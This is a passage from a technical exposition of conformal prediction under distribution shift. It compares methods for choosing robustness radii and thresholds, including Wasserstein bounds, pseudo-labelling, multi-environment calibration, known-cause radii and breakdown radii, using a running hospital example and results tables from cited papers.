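Apart from sampling error, this bound holds for any shift, including the one at South, but it is usually too large to be useful. With many classes, nearly every input has some label that fits so badly that its score exceeds almost all source scores, so F↑ is close to zero over the range of the source scores. The right-hand side is then at least about ½, even if nothing has shifted. The average loss of coverage can never exceed ½, because source coverage averages ½ over all α.

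Correia and Louizos also try a narrower pair of distributions. The lower one uses the scores of labels drawn from the model's probabilities, and the upper one uses the scores of labels drawn uniformly at random. This pair works if the true scores tend to be no lower than the model's confidence implies and no higher than those of random labels. They observed this in most cases but cannot guarantee it, and the inputs cannot show whether it holds. If South's diagnoses differed from the classifier's predictions for more than half of the patients, the upper distribution would no longer bound the true scores from above.

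A small average gap does not guarantee coverage at a particular α. Suppose coverage at the 90% threshold drops by d. Lowering the threshold cannot raise coverage, so coverage is also too low at every level between 0.9 − d and 0.9, and the average gap is at least d²/2. An average gap of 0.05 therefore allows a drop as large as √(2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.32, which means 58% coverage at α = 0.1. This happens if about 32% of the target scores lie just above the threshold. To guarantee 85% coverage at α = 0.1, the average gap must be at most 0.00125.

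The paper's appendix has a bound for a single α, but Correia and Louizos found it loose and of limited practical use. With 300 source cases and 300 target inputs, the sample sizes in their main experiments, the allowance for sampling error alone is 0.17 at 95% confidence.

They use the average bound mainly to learn weights for the calibration scores that minimize the bound. They tested this on iWildCam, which contains photos from wildlife cameras at different sites, and on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures. The table gives average coverage for a target of 90%.

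| Data | No correction | Estimated likelihood ratios | Learned weights, smallest and largest scores | Learned weights, model and random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.6% | 80.3% | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 58.7% | 71.7% | 89.4% | 93.5% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 29.8% | 48.2% | 74.7% | 84.0% |

The improvement is large, but coverage at severity 5 is still well below the target, with a standard deviation of 12 to 15 points. The learned weights do not guarantee coverage and can lower it when there is little or no shift, so Correia and Louizos advise checking for a shift first.

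### A Wasserstein bound and the part that needs labels

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, bound the coverage gap at every single α:

gap ≤ √(2LW).

Here W is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores must move to turn the source distribution into the target, and L is the highest density of the source scores. As with the average gap, if the two distribution functions differ by d at some threshold, the area between them, which equals W, is at least d²/(2L).

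The square root makes the bound loose for small shifts. If the source scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and every score rises by 0.01, coverage at the 90% threshold drops by one percentage point, but the bound allows a drop of 14 points.

Xu and colleagues split W into two distances. The first is between the source scores and the scores the target inputs would have under the old label rule, and exact weighting removes it. The second is between those hypothetical scores and the actual target scores. It measures the conditional shift, and calculating it requires target labels.

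To replace those labels, they assume the target is a mixture of several labelled training sources in unknown proportions. They calculate the second distance for each source and train the model to keep it small. The assumption holds for South only if the sources include hospitals that define the disease as South does.

Under this assumption, the method reduced the coverage gap to 3.2 percentage points across values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 in tests on six regression datasets about aerofoil noise, road traffic and epidemic spread. Its sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a method that protects against the worst mixture, though that method did keep its coverage guarantee. On traffic data from Seattle, weighting alone increased W and gave worse coverage than no correction. Covariate and conditional shift can partly cancel each other, in which case removing only one leaves a larger error.

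### Letting the classifier label the target

The classifier can also supply the missing labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates on target inputs, using the classifier's predictions as labels (pseudo-labels). The paper assumes that each label is as common in the target as in the source, and that each label's inputs have moved by at most a fixed distance. A sensor that adds some noise to every picture of a cat fits this assumption, because the pictures still show cats.

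The paper uses the letter ρ for this distance, but it is in the units of the inputs and is not an f-divergence. If r is the average distance moved within a label, the guarantee is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (classifier's loss on the source) − λr.

The loss is 1 for every misclassified case and between 0 and 1 for a narrowly correct one. The classifier's margin is the true label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The constant λ limits how fast this margin can change as the input changes.

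The user can estimate the loss from source data and λ from the classifier, but not r, because estimating r requires comparing inputs that share a label, and the target inputs have no labels. Siahkali and colleagues assume the limit on the movement is known in advance, for instance from the physics of a sensor. At South, the overall distribution of scans has not changed, but the scans labelled "ill" now include many of a kind that used to be labelled healthy. So r can be large even though the unlabelled data look the same as before.

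The guarantee is weak even when the loss on the new population is known. For CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the loss under mild distortion was 63%. With a coverage target of 80%, this guarantees only 17% coverage, and measured coverage was about 42%. Pseudo-labels make the threshold too low because the predicted label always has the lowest score. The resulting sets contain at most one label, so they can't cover more cases than the classifier gets right.

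Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the pseudo-label with a random label when the classifier's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which they set using labelled source data. They prove that this never lowers coverage compared with plain pseudo-labels, but they do not prove that coverage reaches 1−α. The table shows coverage for a target of 80%, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

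| Data | Source calibration | Pseudo-labels | With random labels | Calibration on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, strong distortion | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% (2.3) | 80.3% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, strong distortion | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% (4.8) | 80.0% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, mild distortion | 75.4% | 42.0% | 93.1% (15.2) | 79.6% (5.8) |
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected pictures | 66.2% | 62.5% | 91.8% (2.3) | 80.1% (1.4) |

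The method's coverage is 27 points below the target on the distorted digits and 13 points above it on CIFAR-100, where the prediction sets are more than twice as large as necessary. Without labels from the new population, a user could not tell whether coverage was too low or too high.

### Predicting conditional shift from covariate shift

Unlabelled inputs cannot identify the conditional shift, but its size may still correlate with the size of the covariate shift. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested this in *Beyond Reweighting*, using two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each hypothesis, they took every pair of sites as source and target and compared the measured effects, such as the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated participants.

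They put both shifts on one scale by dividing by standard deviations. For each covariate, such as age, income or political ideology, they divide the difference in means between the sites by the source's standard deviation. The covariate shift t is the root mean square of these values. If average age differs by 0.3 standard deviations and average income by 0.1, then t = √((0.09 + 0.01)/2) ≈ 0.22. The conditional shift is the change in the effect that remains after adjusting for the covariates, divided by the standard deviation of what the covariates leave unexplained. Without this scaling, the pattern disappeared or the intervals based on it were much wider.

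The conditional shift was usually smaller than t. To test the rule, Jin and colleagues built intervals for the effect at the target site, assuming a conditional shift of at most t. For most hypotheses, the intervals reached the intended 95% coverage over all pairs of sites. An interval contains the target's estimate exactly when the estimated conditional shift is at most t, so the coverage rate is also the rate at which the prediction held. Intervals that ignored the shift or adjusted only for covariates had coverage below 95%. A worst-case method with a KL ball also reached 95%, but its intervals were much wider.

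Jin and colleagues propose a model to explain the pattern, in which many small, independent disturbances change how common each kind of participant is. The disturbances have no preferred direction, so they affect measured and unmeasured characteristics about equally. The experimenter fixes how treatments are assigned, so the disturbances don't affect part of the variation in outcomes, which makes the standardised conditional shift smaller.

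The model alone supports a weaker rule than the data do. With many covariates, t settles near the typical size of a disturbance, while the conditional shift is a single normal draw whose standard deviation may be just as large. If it is, the size of the shift stays below t only about 68% of the time. Reaching 95% requires a standard deviation of about half of t, which was true in these experiments but does not follow from the model.

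The rule can also be converted to a radius. Jin and colleagues note that their approach works for quantities other than treatment effects, so it can be applied to the share β of scores at or below a threshold. The indicator of whether a score is at or below the threshold has standard deviation √(β(1−β)), so a conditional shift of at most t lowers coverage by at most about t√(β(1−β)). The halved chi-square ball allows a loss of √(2ρβ(1−β)), which is the same if ρ = t²/2. For t = 0.22 the radius is 0.025, applied after weighting for the covariate shift. Jin and colleagues also suggest multiplying t by 0.75 times a normal quantile. At 95% confidence this factor is 1.47, which raises the radius to 0.054. However, their evidence concerns average effects and has not established the rule for the coverage of prediction sets.

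If labelled data from the same sites exist for other hypotheses, the user can estimate the usual ratio of the two shifts instead of assuming it is at most 1. In the replication projects, this gave coverage close to 95%, with intervals almost as short as those computed from the true ratios.

Jin and colleagues limit their claim to settings where everyone tries to repeat the same study and the differences arise by accident. A deliberate change in recruitment, such as from university students to middle-aged participants, would break the link between the two shifts, and so would a change that affects only the labels. At South, the scans are the same as in the source, so t is zero apart from sampling noise, and the predicted radius is close to zero although ρ* is 1.29.

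## Bounding the radius from several past environments

A hospital network that has used a model at several sites has examples of how far one population can lie from another. Suppose each of K past environments has labelled data, and let P_k be the score distribution of environment k. The user fixes a centre P0, the distribution whose scores are used to set the threshold, and computes r_k = D_f(P_k‖P0) for each environment. The simplest rule sets ρ to the largest r_k. Assume for now that the user knows these values exactly.

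### The largest radius covers every mixture

Suppose the target takes a share π_k of its cases from environment k. Its likelihood ratio to the centre is then the weighted average of the environments' ratios L_k = dP_k/dP0. Since f is convex,

f(π₁L₁ + … + π_K L_K) ≤ π₁ f(L₁) + … + π_K f(L_K).

Averaging both sides over P0 gives

D_f(P‖P0) ≤ π₁r₁ + … + π_K r_K ≤ max r_k.

The ball that contains all K environments therefore contains every mixture of them, and the user doesn't need to know the proportions.

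In an example with four hospitals and α = 0.1, 10% of scores at the centre lie above the 90% quantile, compared with 8%, 12%, 15% and 19% at the hospitals. Among scores above that quantile, and among those below it, each hospital has the same distribution as the centre. The halved chi-square divergences are then (share − 0.1)²/0.18, or 0.002, 0.002, 0.014 and 0.045. A radius of 0.045 raises the quantile level from 0.9 to 0.959, which gives 92% coverage at the fourth hospital and at least that much for any mixture of the four.

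Now the network adds a fifth hospital, where 40% of scores lie above the centre's 90% quantile. That share is at most 19% in any mixture of the first four, so the proof doesn't apply. The fifth hospital's ρ* is 0.5 and its coverage is 84%, but another population at the same distance could have coverage as low as 76%. Adding a hundred more hospitals like the first four would leave the largest radius at about 0.045 and wouldn't improve coverage at the fifth.

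Pooling the environments to form the centre can make the radii misleadingly reassuring, because it caps them however much the environments differ. If P0 is an equal mixture of the K environments, no score is more than K times as probable in any of them as in P0. Every halved chi-square radius is then at most (K−1)/2, and every KL radius at most ln K. For four hospitals, the caps are 1.5 and 1.39. These caps don't apply to a fifth hospital outside the mixture, whose radius can be infinite.

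### A conformal bound on the next environment's radius

The user can draw conclusions about an environment outside the mixtures only with an assumption that connects it to the past ones. The usual assumption is exchangeability, applied to whole environments instead of single cases. If the K past environments and the new one are exchangeable, so are their radii around a fixed centre. The new radius is then equally likely to have any rank among the K+1, so the ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest of the K past radii is at least as large as the new one with probability 1−δ.

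The calculation is the same as for scores, but the sample is now a few sites instead of 999 cases. The position can't exceed K, so δ can't be smaller than 1/(K+1). Reaching δ = 0.1 therefore takes at least nine environments, and δ = 0.05 takes at least 19. With four, even the largest radius holds with probability only 0.8. By the product rule for estimated radii, the overall coverage guarantee at α = 0.1 is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

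| Past environments | Probability that the largest radius holds | Overall coverage guarantee at α = 0.1 | Share of future environments within the largest radius, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 47% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 72% |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 85% |
| 59 | 0.983 | 0.885 | 95% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.891 | 97% |

A smaller α can restore the overall guarantee to 90%, but only with ten or more environments. With 19 environments, α = 0.05 is enough.

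The probability of 0.8 in the second column is an average over all the sets of four environments a user might have had. The last column shows how much lower it can be for a particular set: one user in twenty has four environments so similar that fewer than 47% of future ones fall within the largest radius. (This column assumes that environments are drawn independently, which is slightly stronger than exchangeability.) *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) proves two guarantees for a KL radius, one on average and one that holds with high probability for the calibration data at hand. Its calibration units are single samples, each of which a neural network encodes as a distribution, so many are easy to collect, whereas a hospital network can't produce 59 more hospitals.

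Exchangeability is also a stronger assumption for hospitals than for patients. It holds if the network picked its first sites at random from a longer list and will pick the next one the same way, but not if it started with its best-run hospitals. If the next environment is a different hospital, 19 departments of one hospital do not count as 19 environments.

### A separate centre

The rank argument works only if the new radius is computed in the same way as the old ones. With a pooled centre it isn't, because the pool includes the old environments but not the new one, which pulls the centre towards the old ones. In an extreme case, the scores of 19 environments do not overlap at all, and each environment lies at a halved chi-square distance of 9 from their pooled distribution. A twentieth environment whose scores overlap with none of the others lies at an infinite distance, so a bound that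 should hold 95% of the time never holds.

Training causes the same problem. A model's scores are usually lower in the environments that supplied its training data than in a new one. So the model, the score and the centre should come from data other than the environments that supply the radii. A network of 25 hospitals could train on five, use a sixth as the centre, and keep 19 for the radii. It also has to choose the sixth before comparing the hospitals, because picking the one that minimises the largest radius would again make the centre depend on the 19 hospitals but not on the next one.

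This is expensive when environments are scarce. With ten hospitals, the same division leaves four.

### Estimated radii

The user has only samples from each environment, and so must estimate r_k. The rank argument then bounds the estimate the user would have obtained in the new environment, not the true radius. Suppose every environment has a true halved chi-square radius of 0.05, but a coarse histogram gives an estimate of 0.02 each time. The rule returns 0.02, which is too small for every new environment instead of one in twenty, and coverage can fall to 87.4%. Overestimating the radius only makes the prediction sets larger.

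No sample can bound a KL or chi-square divergence from above without further assumptions, so the user can instead rank the gaps Δ, where Δ is the largest shortfall in the share of scores below any threshold. Suppose 19 hospitals have 1,000 labels each and the largest observed gap is 0.03. The one-sided DKW inequality adds 0.039 for sampling error at 95% confidence, so the radius is 0.069 and the quantile level at α = 0.1 is 0.969. If the new hospital is exchangeable with the 19, a gap measured from 1,000 of its labels would exceed the largest of theirs with probability at most 0.05, and its true gap would exceed that measured gap by more than 0.039 with probability at most 0.05. The sets therefore cover at least 90% of the new hospital's cases with probability at least 0.90.

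Guo (2026) proves the general version of this step as Corollary 7.14 of *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*. The user calibrates on a stand-in for each radius, and the stand-in for the new environment must be at least as large as the true radius with probability 1−γ. The bound then holds with probability 1−δ−γ, or 1−δ if the stand-in can never be too small.

### Learning the radius from features of the environment

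If some tasks are visibly more unusual than others, a single radius for every new task is larger than necessary for the more typical ones. Guo therefore trains a model to predict the radius from features of a task, such as its sample size or volatility, and corrects the prediction using the model's errors on K calibration tasks. Each error is the true radius minus the predicted one. The radius for a new task is the predicted radius plus the ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest error, or zero if the sum is negative. According to Theorem 7.13, this radius is large enough with probability 1−δ if the tasks are exchangeable, even if the predictions are poor.

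The work concerns robust optimisation, not prediction sets. Each task is a decision problem, such as how much stock to order, and the aim is to minimise the worst expected cost over a Wasserstein ball. Each ball surrounds an estimate made for that task alone, so its radius measures estimation error rather than distance from one fixed source population. The rank argument doesn't depend on these details and works just as well for f-divergences from a fixed P0.

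Guo tested it on simulated tasks with a 95% target. The table gives the share of tasks whose true distribution lay inside the ball, for 25,000 stock-ordering tasks and 4,000 investment portfolios.

| Radius | Stock orders: inside the ball | Stock orders: mean radius | Portfolios: inside the ball | Portfolios: mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, ball around the sample | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0% | 0.029 |
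| Learned, not calibrated | 95.6% | 10.0 | 80.9% | 0.130 |
| Learned and calibrated | 95.5% | 10.0 | 95.3% | 0.138 |
| Fixed | 99.1% | 26.6 | 100% | 1.119 |

For the portfolios, a 6% increase in the average radius closed a gap of 14 percentage points. The portfolio distances are numerical approximations, and in about half of the tasks at least one of the calculations had not fully converged. The 95.5% for stock orders is also an average, and the share ranged from 84% to 98% across the 25 combinations of demand distribution and sample size. A user who knows that the next environment is of a difficult kind therefore can't rely on the average.

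Calibration hardly changed the decisions. In the stock-ordering problem, a larger radius adds the same penalty to every order quantity, so the best order does not change. With prediction sets, however, a larger radius always raises the level of the threshold.

The calibrated ball contained the true distribution less often when the new tasks differed in kind from the calibration tasks. With a centre that depended on the task's inputs, the ball contained it in 94.7% of tasks similar to the calibration tasks, 91% and 76% of tasks from two unseen ranges of inputs, and 19% of tasks for which the predictive model had the wrong form.

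Guo warns that cutting one chronological record into periods does not make the periods exchangeable tasks, because their order in time still matters. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change, a radius calibrated as if they were exchangeable was large enough at only 59% of the steps. A rule that adjusts the radius after each result reached 95%, but took 123 steps to recover from the change. In a test on real portfolios, there were also too few calibration periods. Calibration required the value at position ⌈13 × 0.95⌉ = 13, but there were only 12 periods, so the radius was infinite. Twelve months of hospital records have the same two problems, since the months are ordered in time and are too few to calibrate a finite radius at the 95% level.

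For prediction sets, an obvious feature is the shift in the inputs, which the user can measure at a new site without labels. The rule based on the work of Jin and colleagues predicts a conditional radius of t²/2 from a covariate shift of size t, but there is no evidence that it ensures coverage. With 19 past sites, the user could calculate how far each site's conditional radius exceeded t²/2 and add the largest excess to the prediction for the new site. If the prediction is 0.025 and the largest excess is 0.03, the radius is 0.055. The bound then requires exchangeability and adequate estimates of the past radii, but it no longer requires the rule to be correct.

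### Choosing the radius by its past success

A radius can be large enough for the guarantee to hold even when the ball doesn't contain the new distribution, as the sufficient radius shows. In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, another paper on robust optimisation, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) choose the radius in their experiments by testing whether the guarantee holds. For each candidate radius, they find the best robust decision and its certificate, which is the worst expected cost of that decision over the ball. They then split 500 fresh outcomes into 50 batches of ten and count the batches whose average cost is at most the certificate. They choose the smallest candidate radius for which at least 45 batches meet this condition.

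They state that success on these batches is not the same as containing the whole distribution, which their theorems require, so the theorems do not cover the rule. They tune the radius on the preceding 12 months in an application to power outages in Indianapolis, so Guo's warning about time series also applies.

The idea transfers to prediction sets if past environments replace the batches. The user would look for the smallest radius whose sets reach 90% coverage in enough of them. A larger radius never lowers the threshold, so each environment has a smallest radius that reaches 90% coverage, and the user can rank these radii. With 50 exchangeable environments, the 46th smallest radius reaches that coverage in the next environment with probability at least 90%, whereas the 45th falls just short of that probability. In the optimisation problem, the decision changes with the radius, so a larger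 radius need not succeed more often, and the user can't simply move up a rank to correct the shortfall.

A sufficient radius is just a threshold converted to a radius, so using the 46th smallest radius gives a threshold equal to the 46th smallest of the environments' own 90% quantiles, unless the ordinary threshold is already higher. The user can therefore rank the quantiles directly, without a centre or a choice of f.

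### Calibrating across environments without a radius

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a split conformal method that trains a model on some environments and computes the ordinary conformal threshold in each of the K others. It then uses the ⌈(1−δ)(K+1)⌉-th smallest of these thresholds. With probability at least 1−δ, the resulting prediction sets cover at least a fraction 1−α of the sample from a new environment exchangeable with the earlier ones. Cases within an environment may depend on one another, because the proof relies only on exchangeability between environments.

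Using the highest of the past environments' own quantiles as the threshold requires as many environments as bounding the radius, 19 for δ = 0.05, but gives a lower threshold. In the four-hospital example, the highest of the hospitals' own 90% quantiles lies at the centre's 94.7% quantile, compared with 95.9% for the ball. Each threshold is high enough for the next hospital with probability 0.8.

Setting half of the environments aside for training is a drawback when there are few. The second method of Duchi and colleagues, the multi-environment jackknife, avoids this split. It leaves out one environment at a time, trains a model on the rest and finds the 1−α quantile of the errors in the omitted environment. The interval for a new input runs from the lowest of the K predictions minus the chosen quantile to the highest prediction plus that quantile. All K environments supply both training data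 and quantiles, and the guarantee is the same. However, the method requires K rounds of training, and the interval widens when the K models disagree.

Two experiments show when each method is preferable. In the first, 15 electrodes each took about 20,000 measurements of known dopamine concentrations. Duchi and colleagues trained and calibrated on five electrodes and tested on ten, repeating this 100 times. Both methods achieved valid coverage, and the jackknife tended to give shorter intervals. The split method had only two or three electrodes left for calibration, and for δ below 0.33 it returned the full range of 0 to 2,000 nanomolar whatever the value of α.

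The second experiment used pictures of 57 kinds of animals from 219 wildlife cameras, with 50 cameras for training and calibration and 169 for testing. Half of the 50 cameras is 25, which is enough for δ = 0.05, and here the split method gave the smaller prediction sets.

With a small δ, the most unusual past environments determine the threshold for every new environment. Duchi and colleagues reduce this effect with a few labels from the new environment, 30 per electrode or 20 per camera. They divide the scores in each environment by the 95% quantile of a small labelled sample from it, rank the rescaled quantiles, and multiply the resulting threshold by the new environment's own factor. With 20 or 30 labels, this factor is the largest score among them. The prediction sets kept their coverage and became smaller for moderate values of α, but improved little when 1−α was close to 1. At α = 0.1,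 the 30 labels would also be enough to calibrate directly with 95% confidence, without any past environments.

If a guarantee for the average case is enough, hierarchical conformal prediction makes better use of few environments. This earlier method, which Duchi and colleagues use for comparison, gives every environment equal weight and guarantees that the prediction set contains the label of a single case from a new environment with probability 1−α. With nine calibration environments it guarantees 90%, whereas the largest radius at α = 0.1 guarantees 81%. Once Duchi and colleagues matched the settings, their own methods gave sets of similar size and coverage.

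None of these methods gives a guarantee for one particular new environment. The probability 1−δ refers to the draw of environments, and Duchi and colleagues show that coverage conditional on the environment is essentially impossible without further assumptions.

### Covering every source

A user may know that future cases will come from the same K sites, but not from which one. The sites then need not be exchangeable, and two are enough. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, calibrate an ordinary conformal set for each site and take the union. The union contains the set for whichever site a case comes from, so coverage is at least 1−α for every site and every mixture of sites. The largest-radius rule gives the same guarantee for mixtures, but it requires estimating divergences. If all sites share one score, the union uses the highest of the K thresholds.

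A plain union can be large, especially if the sources favour different labels. Yang and Jin ask which set is the smallest that covers a share 1−α under every source for a given input x. The answer has the form

{ y : λ₁(x) f₁(y|x) + … + λ_K(x) f_K(y|x) > 1 },

apart from ties, where f_k(y|x) is the probability or density of label y in source k. The weight λ_k(x) is positive only where source k is among the hardest to cover. The method estimates the densities and weights from training data, uses the weighted sum as a shared score and then takes the union as before. Poor estimates make the sets larger but leave the coverage guarantee intact.

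In simulations with three sources, six classes and a 90% target, the combined sets were 34% smaller than the plain union, and coverage in the worst source was close to 90%. In regression, the intervals were about 22% narrower. The applications were satellite images from six world regions, a wealth index for urban and rural areas, and medical use by race. On the wealth index, calibrating on only urban or only rural areas gave coverage as low as about 60% in the other. The combined sets kept coverage near 90% in both and were narrower than the plain union.

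These results do not extend to a seventh region. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) also needs no radius, but it assumes that only the inputs differ between sources and target, so it does not cover a site that diagnoses differently. For each new input, it picks the source with the most training data nearby. Its coverage is approximate, and the error depends on how many calibration cases lie near the input and how quickly the score distribution changes around it.

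### When a ball still adds protection

A threshold calibrated across environments protects against a new environment like the past ones, but it leaves no margin for changes that none of the past environments experienced. For example, the next hospital may be typical when it joins but replace its scanner a year later. The user can add a ball for that change alone. If the later population lies within a halved chi-square radius of 0.01 of an environment that is exchangeable with the past ones, the user ranks the environments' 93.5% quantiles instead of their 90% quantiles. With probability 1−δ, the new hospital then has coverage of about 93.5% before the change and about 90% after it. In the example with four hospitals, the threshold moves from the centre's 94.7% quantile to its 96.6% quantile.

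The radius of 0.01 is again an assumption, but it only has to cover the change that we can't observe in past environments. The same addition works for the union of sources, where it protects against a population that is close to one source but isn't a mixture of them. With fewer than nine past environments, a ball is the only way to state a guarantee at δ = 0.1, because ranking so few environments can't give a finite threshold.

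### Random shifts of a common strength

Ranking environments uses only one number from each, so it needs many of them. A model of how shifts arise can use more information from each. In *Calibrated inference*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022) assume the same kind of small, undirected random disturbances as Jin and colleagues, and widen confidence intervals to account for both these disturbances and sampling error. In their example, they estimate the extra uncertainty from regression estimates of the same effect with different sets of adjustment variables. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) extends the random model to several datasets, each a separate perturbation of a common distribution. Its intervals are valid on average over both the samples and the shifts.

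In such a model, an event with probability p at the centre has a random probability in each environment, with a standard deviation of κ√(p(1−p)). The strength κ is the same for every event. Ten unrelated characteristics in four hospitals therefore provide 40 standardised differences from which to estimate κ, once the user has subtracted the part due to sampling error. If the changes are roughly normal, a threshold at source level β has at least 90% coverage in a new environment with probability 0.95 when

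β − 1.645 κ √(β(1−β)) = 0.90.

This is the equation for a halved chi-square ball with ρ = 1.35κ². For κ = 0.1, the radius is 0.0135 and the level is 0.939.

The radius is so small because random changes on the same side of a threshold largely cancel out. They don't cancel in the full divergence. If the random changes affect 1,000 equally likely ranges of scores separately, ρ* averages about 5 at κ = 0.1, and the largest-radius rule would give a radius of about that size. For the same four hospitals, the random model gives a useful set with a stated probability of 0.95, whereas exchangeability alone allows at most 0.8. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that shifts have no direction, which a new definition of the disease, like South's, would violate.

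## Fixing the radius by assumption and sweeping it

A user with no data from the new population may still know how it will differ. A factory may know how much noise a cheaper sensor adds, and a survey company may know from audits how often its staff enter a wrong label. The user can use such knowledge to set the radius before any new data arrive. Without it, the user can try a range of radii and find the one at which a conclusion no longer follows from the prediction sets.

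### Radii from a known cause

Suppose each target case is a draw from the source that some error has altered with probability at most p. These alterations change the probability of any event by at most p, so the total variation distance between source and target is at most p, whichever cases the error affects and however it changes them. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.03, the quantile level is 0.93 and the threshold is the 930th smallest of 999 scores.

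Other causes of shift need a different description. Suppose a clinic will stop treating 5% of its patients, but nobody knows which 5%. The remaining patients are a share δ = 0.95 of the source, so the level 1−αδ is enough, because it protects every subgroup of that size. Here that level is 0.905, and the threshold is the 905th score. The total variation distance can be as large as 0.05, and a user who entered 0.05 as the radius would get the 950th score. That radius also protects against 5% of the patients being replaced by harder ones, which will not happen at this clinic.

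### Noise and wrong labels in images

Sensor noise alters nearly every case, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball allows for this with a second parameter, ε, the distance every score may move. The resulting threshold is the total variation threshold plus ε.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested this ball on MNIST and ImageNet with disturbances of known size. They added random noise between −u and u to every pixel of the test images and replaced a random share p of the test labels with a neighbouring label. The three settings ranged from p = 0.01 and u = 0.25 to p = 0.05 and u = 1, with u in units of normalised pixel values. The score was the negative log-probability of the label, and the coverage target was 90%.

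They set ρ = p, which the argument above justifies for any classifier. The theory suggests setting ε = ku, where k is the score's Lipschitz constant, the most the score can change per unit of change in the image. They found that estimates of k gave a very loose bound, because the score may be steep far from any real image. They used k = 2 instead, which kept coverage valid at every noise level they tried. At u = 1, this adds 2 to the threshold, which admits labels about 7.4 times less probable than the quantile alone would.

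Unlike ρ, ε has no proof behind it, because two is not an upper bound on the steepness of the score. Only the labels of the noisy test images showed that two was large enough, so anyone using a different classifier or another kind of noise would have to check again.

Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the disturbances grew, while the Lévy–Prokhorov and chi-square sets kept theirs. These two kinds of set were similar in size on ImageNet, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were much smaller on MNIST. However, Aolaritei and colleagues tuned the chi-square radius by hand for each setting because they judged the published procedures for estimating it too complex and restrictive. They report that coverage was highly sensitive to this radius, which made it hard to find one that was just large enough. The square root in the chi-square formula probably contributes to this sensitivity. Under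 the halved convention, at α = 0.1, a radius of 0.001 already raises the level by 1.3 percentage points, and a radius of 0.01 raises it by only 3.5.

### The breakdown radius

If the user knows nothing about the cause of the shift, they can treat ρ as a sensitivity parameter. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a house in a new city would sell for more than the 250,000 euros owed on it. The model's estimate is 300,000 euros, and the score is the absolute error. The prediction set contains only prices above 250,000 euros as long as the threshold is below 50,000 euros. Of the 999 calibration errors, 955 are below 50,000 euros.

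The table shows the result over a grid of halved chi-square radii at α = 0.1, with invented errors.

| Radius | Threshold among 999 scores | Threshold in euros | Lower end of the interval | Worth more than the debt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900th | 40,000 | 260,000 | yes |
| 0.01 | 935th | 45,000 | 255,000 | yes |
| 0.02 | 946th | 47,500 | 252,500 | yes |
| 0.03 | 953rd | 49,500 | 250,500 | yes |
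| 0.04 | 958th | 51,000 | 249,000 | no |
| 0.05 | 962nd | 52,500 | 247,500 | no |

The breakdown radius is the largest one at which the conclusion still follows. No grid is necessary to find it. The highest threshold the bank can accept is the 955th score, so the level can be at most 0.955, and the two-coin formula gives

(0.955 − 0.9)² / (2 × 0.955 × 0.045) ≈ 0.035.

A plot of interval width against ρ is still useful because it shows how much wider the intervals get as protection increases. The grid of ρ values should be finer near zero, where the level rises fastest.

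The breakdown radius is 0.026 in KL divergence and 0.055 in total variation. All three numbers mean that the share of errors of at least 50,000 euros would have to rise from 4.5%, counting the new case as one of them, to 10%. The 4.5% is also the conformal p-value of the claim that the house is worth no more than the debt. Any report should give both percentages next to the radius, since a reader can judge them without knowing f.

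The bank worries only about estimates that are too high, so a one-sided score, the estimate minus the price, would suit it better. If half of the 44 large errors are overestimates, the breakdown radius rises from 0.035 to 0.13. The bank has to choose the score before it looks at the calibration data.

### Why trying many radii needs no correction

Reading off the breakdown radius after seeing the data requires no correction if the prediction sets are nested, meaning that a larger radius never removes a label. A correction would normally be needed because the procedure looks like a search for a favourable result.

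Write C(ρ) for the prediction set at radius ρ and A for the labels that agree with the conclusion, here all prices above 250,000 euros. The conclusion follows at radius ρ if C(ρ) lies entirely inside A. Let ρ̂ be the breakdown radius, and suppose that the conclusion is false although it survived up to the true shift:

1. The true label lies outside A, because the conclusion is false.
2. C(ρ*) lies inside C(ρ̂), because ρ̂ ≥ ρ* and the sets are nested.
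3. C(ρ̂) lies inside A, by the definition of ρ̂.
4. The true label therefore lies outside C(ρ*).

The robust guarantee limits the probability of the last event to α. Hence

P(the conclusion is false and ρ̂ ≥ ρ*) ≤ α.

The analyst can examine any number of radii, because only the set at ρ* can produce the error. They can even choose the conclusion after seeing the sets, since step 4 does not depend on A. But the sets must all come from the same model, score and calibration sample, because splitting the data afresh for each radius breaks the nesting that the proof requires.

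The guarantee limits to 10% the probability that a conclusion is false and still survives up to ρ*. This does not imply that 90% of the surviving conclusions are true. Among 1,000 houses, the guarantee allows an average of up to 100 false conclusions that survive. If only 200 conclusions survive, half of those could be false.

If ρ* is larger than ρ̂, the conclusion may still be true, but the robust set no longer implies it.

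### The Γ-value for individual treatment effects

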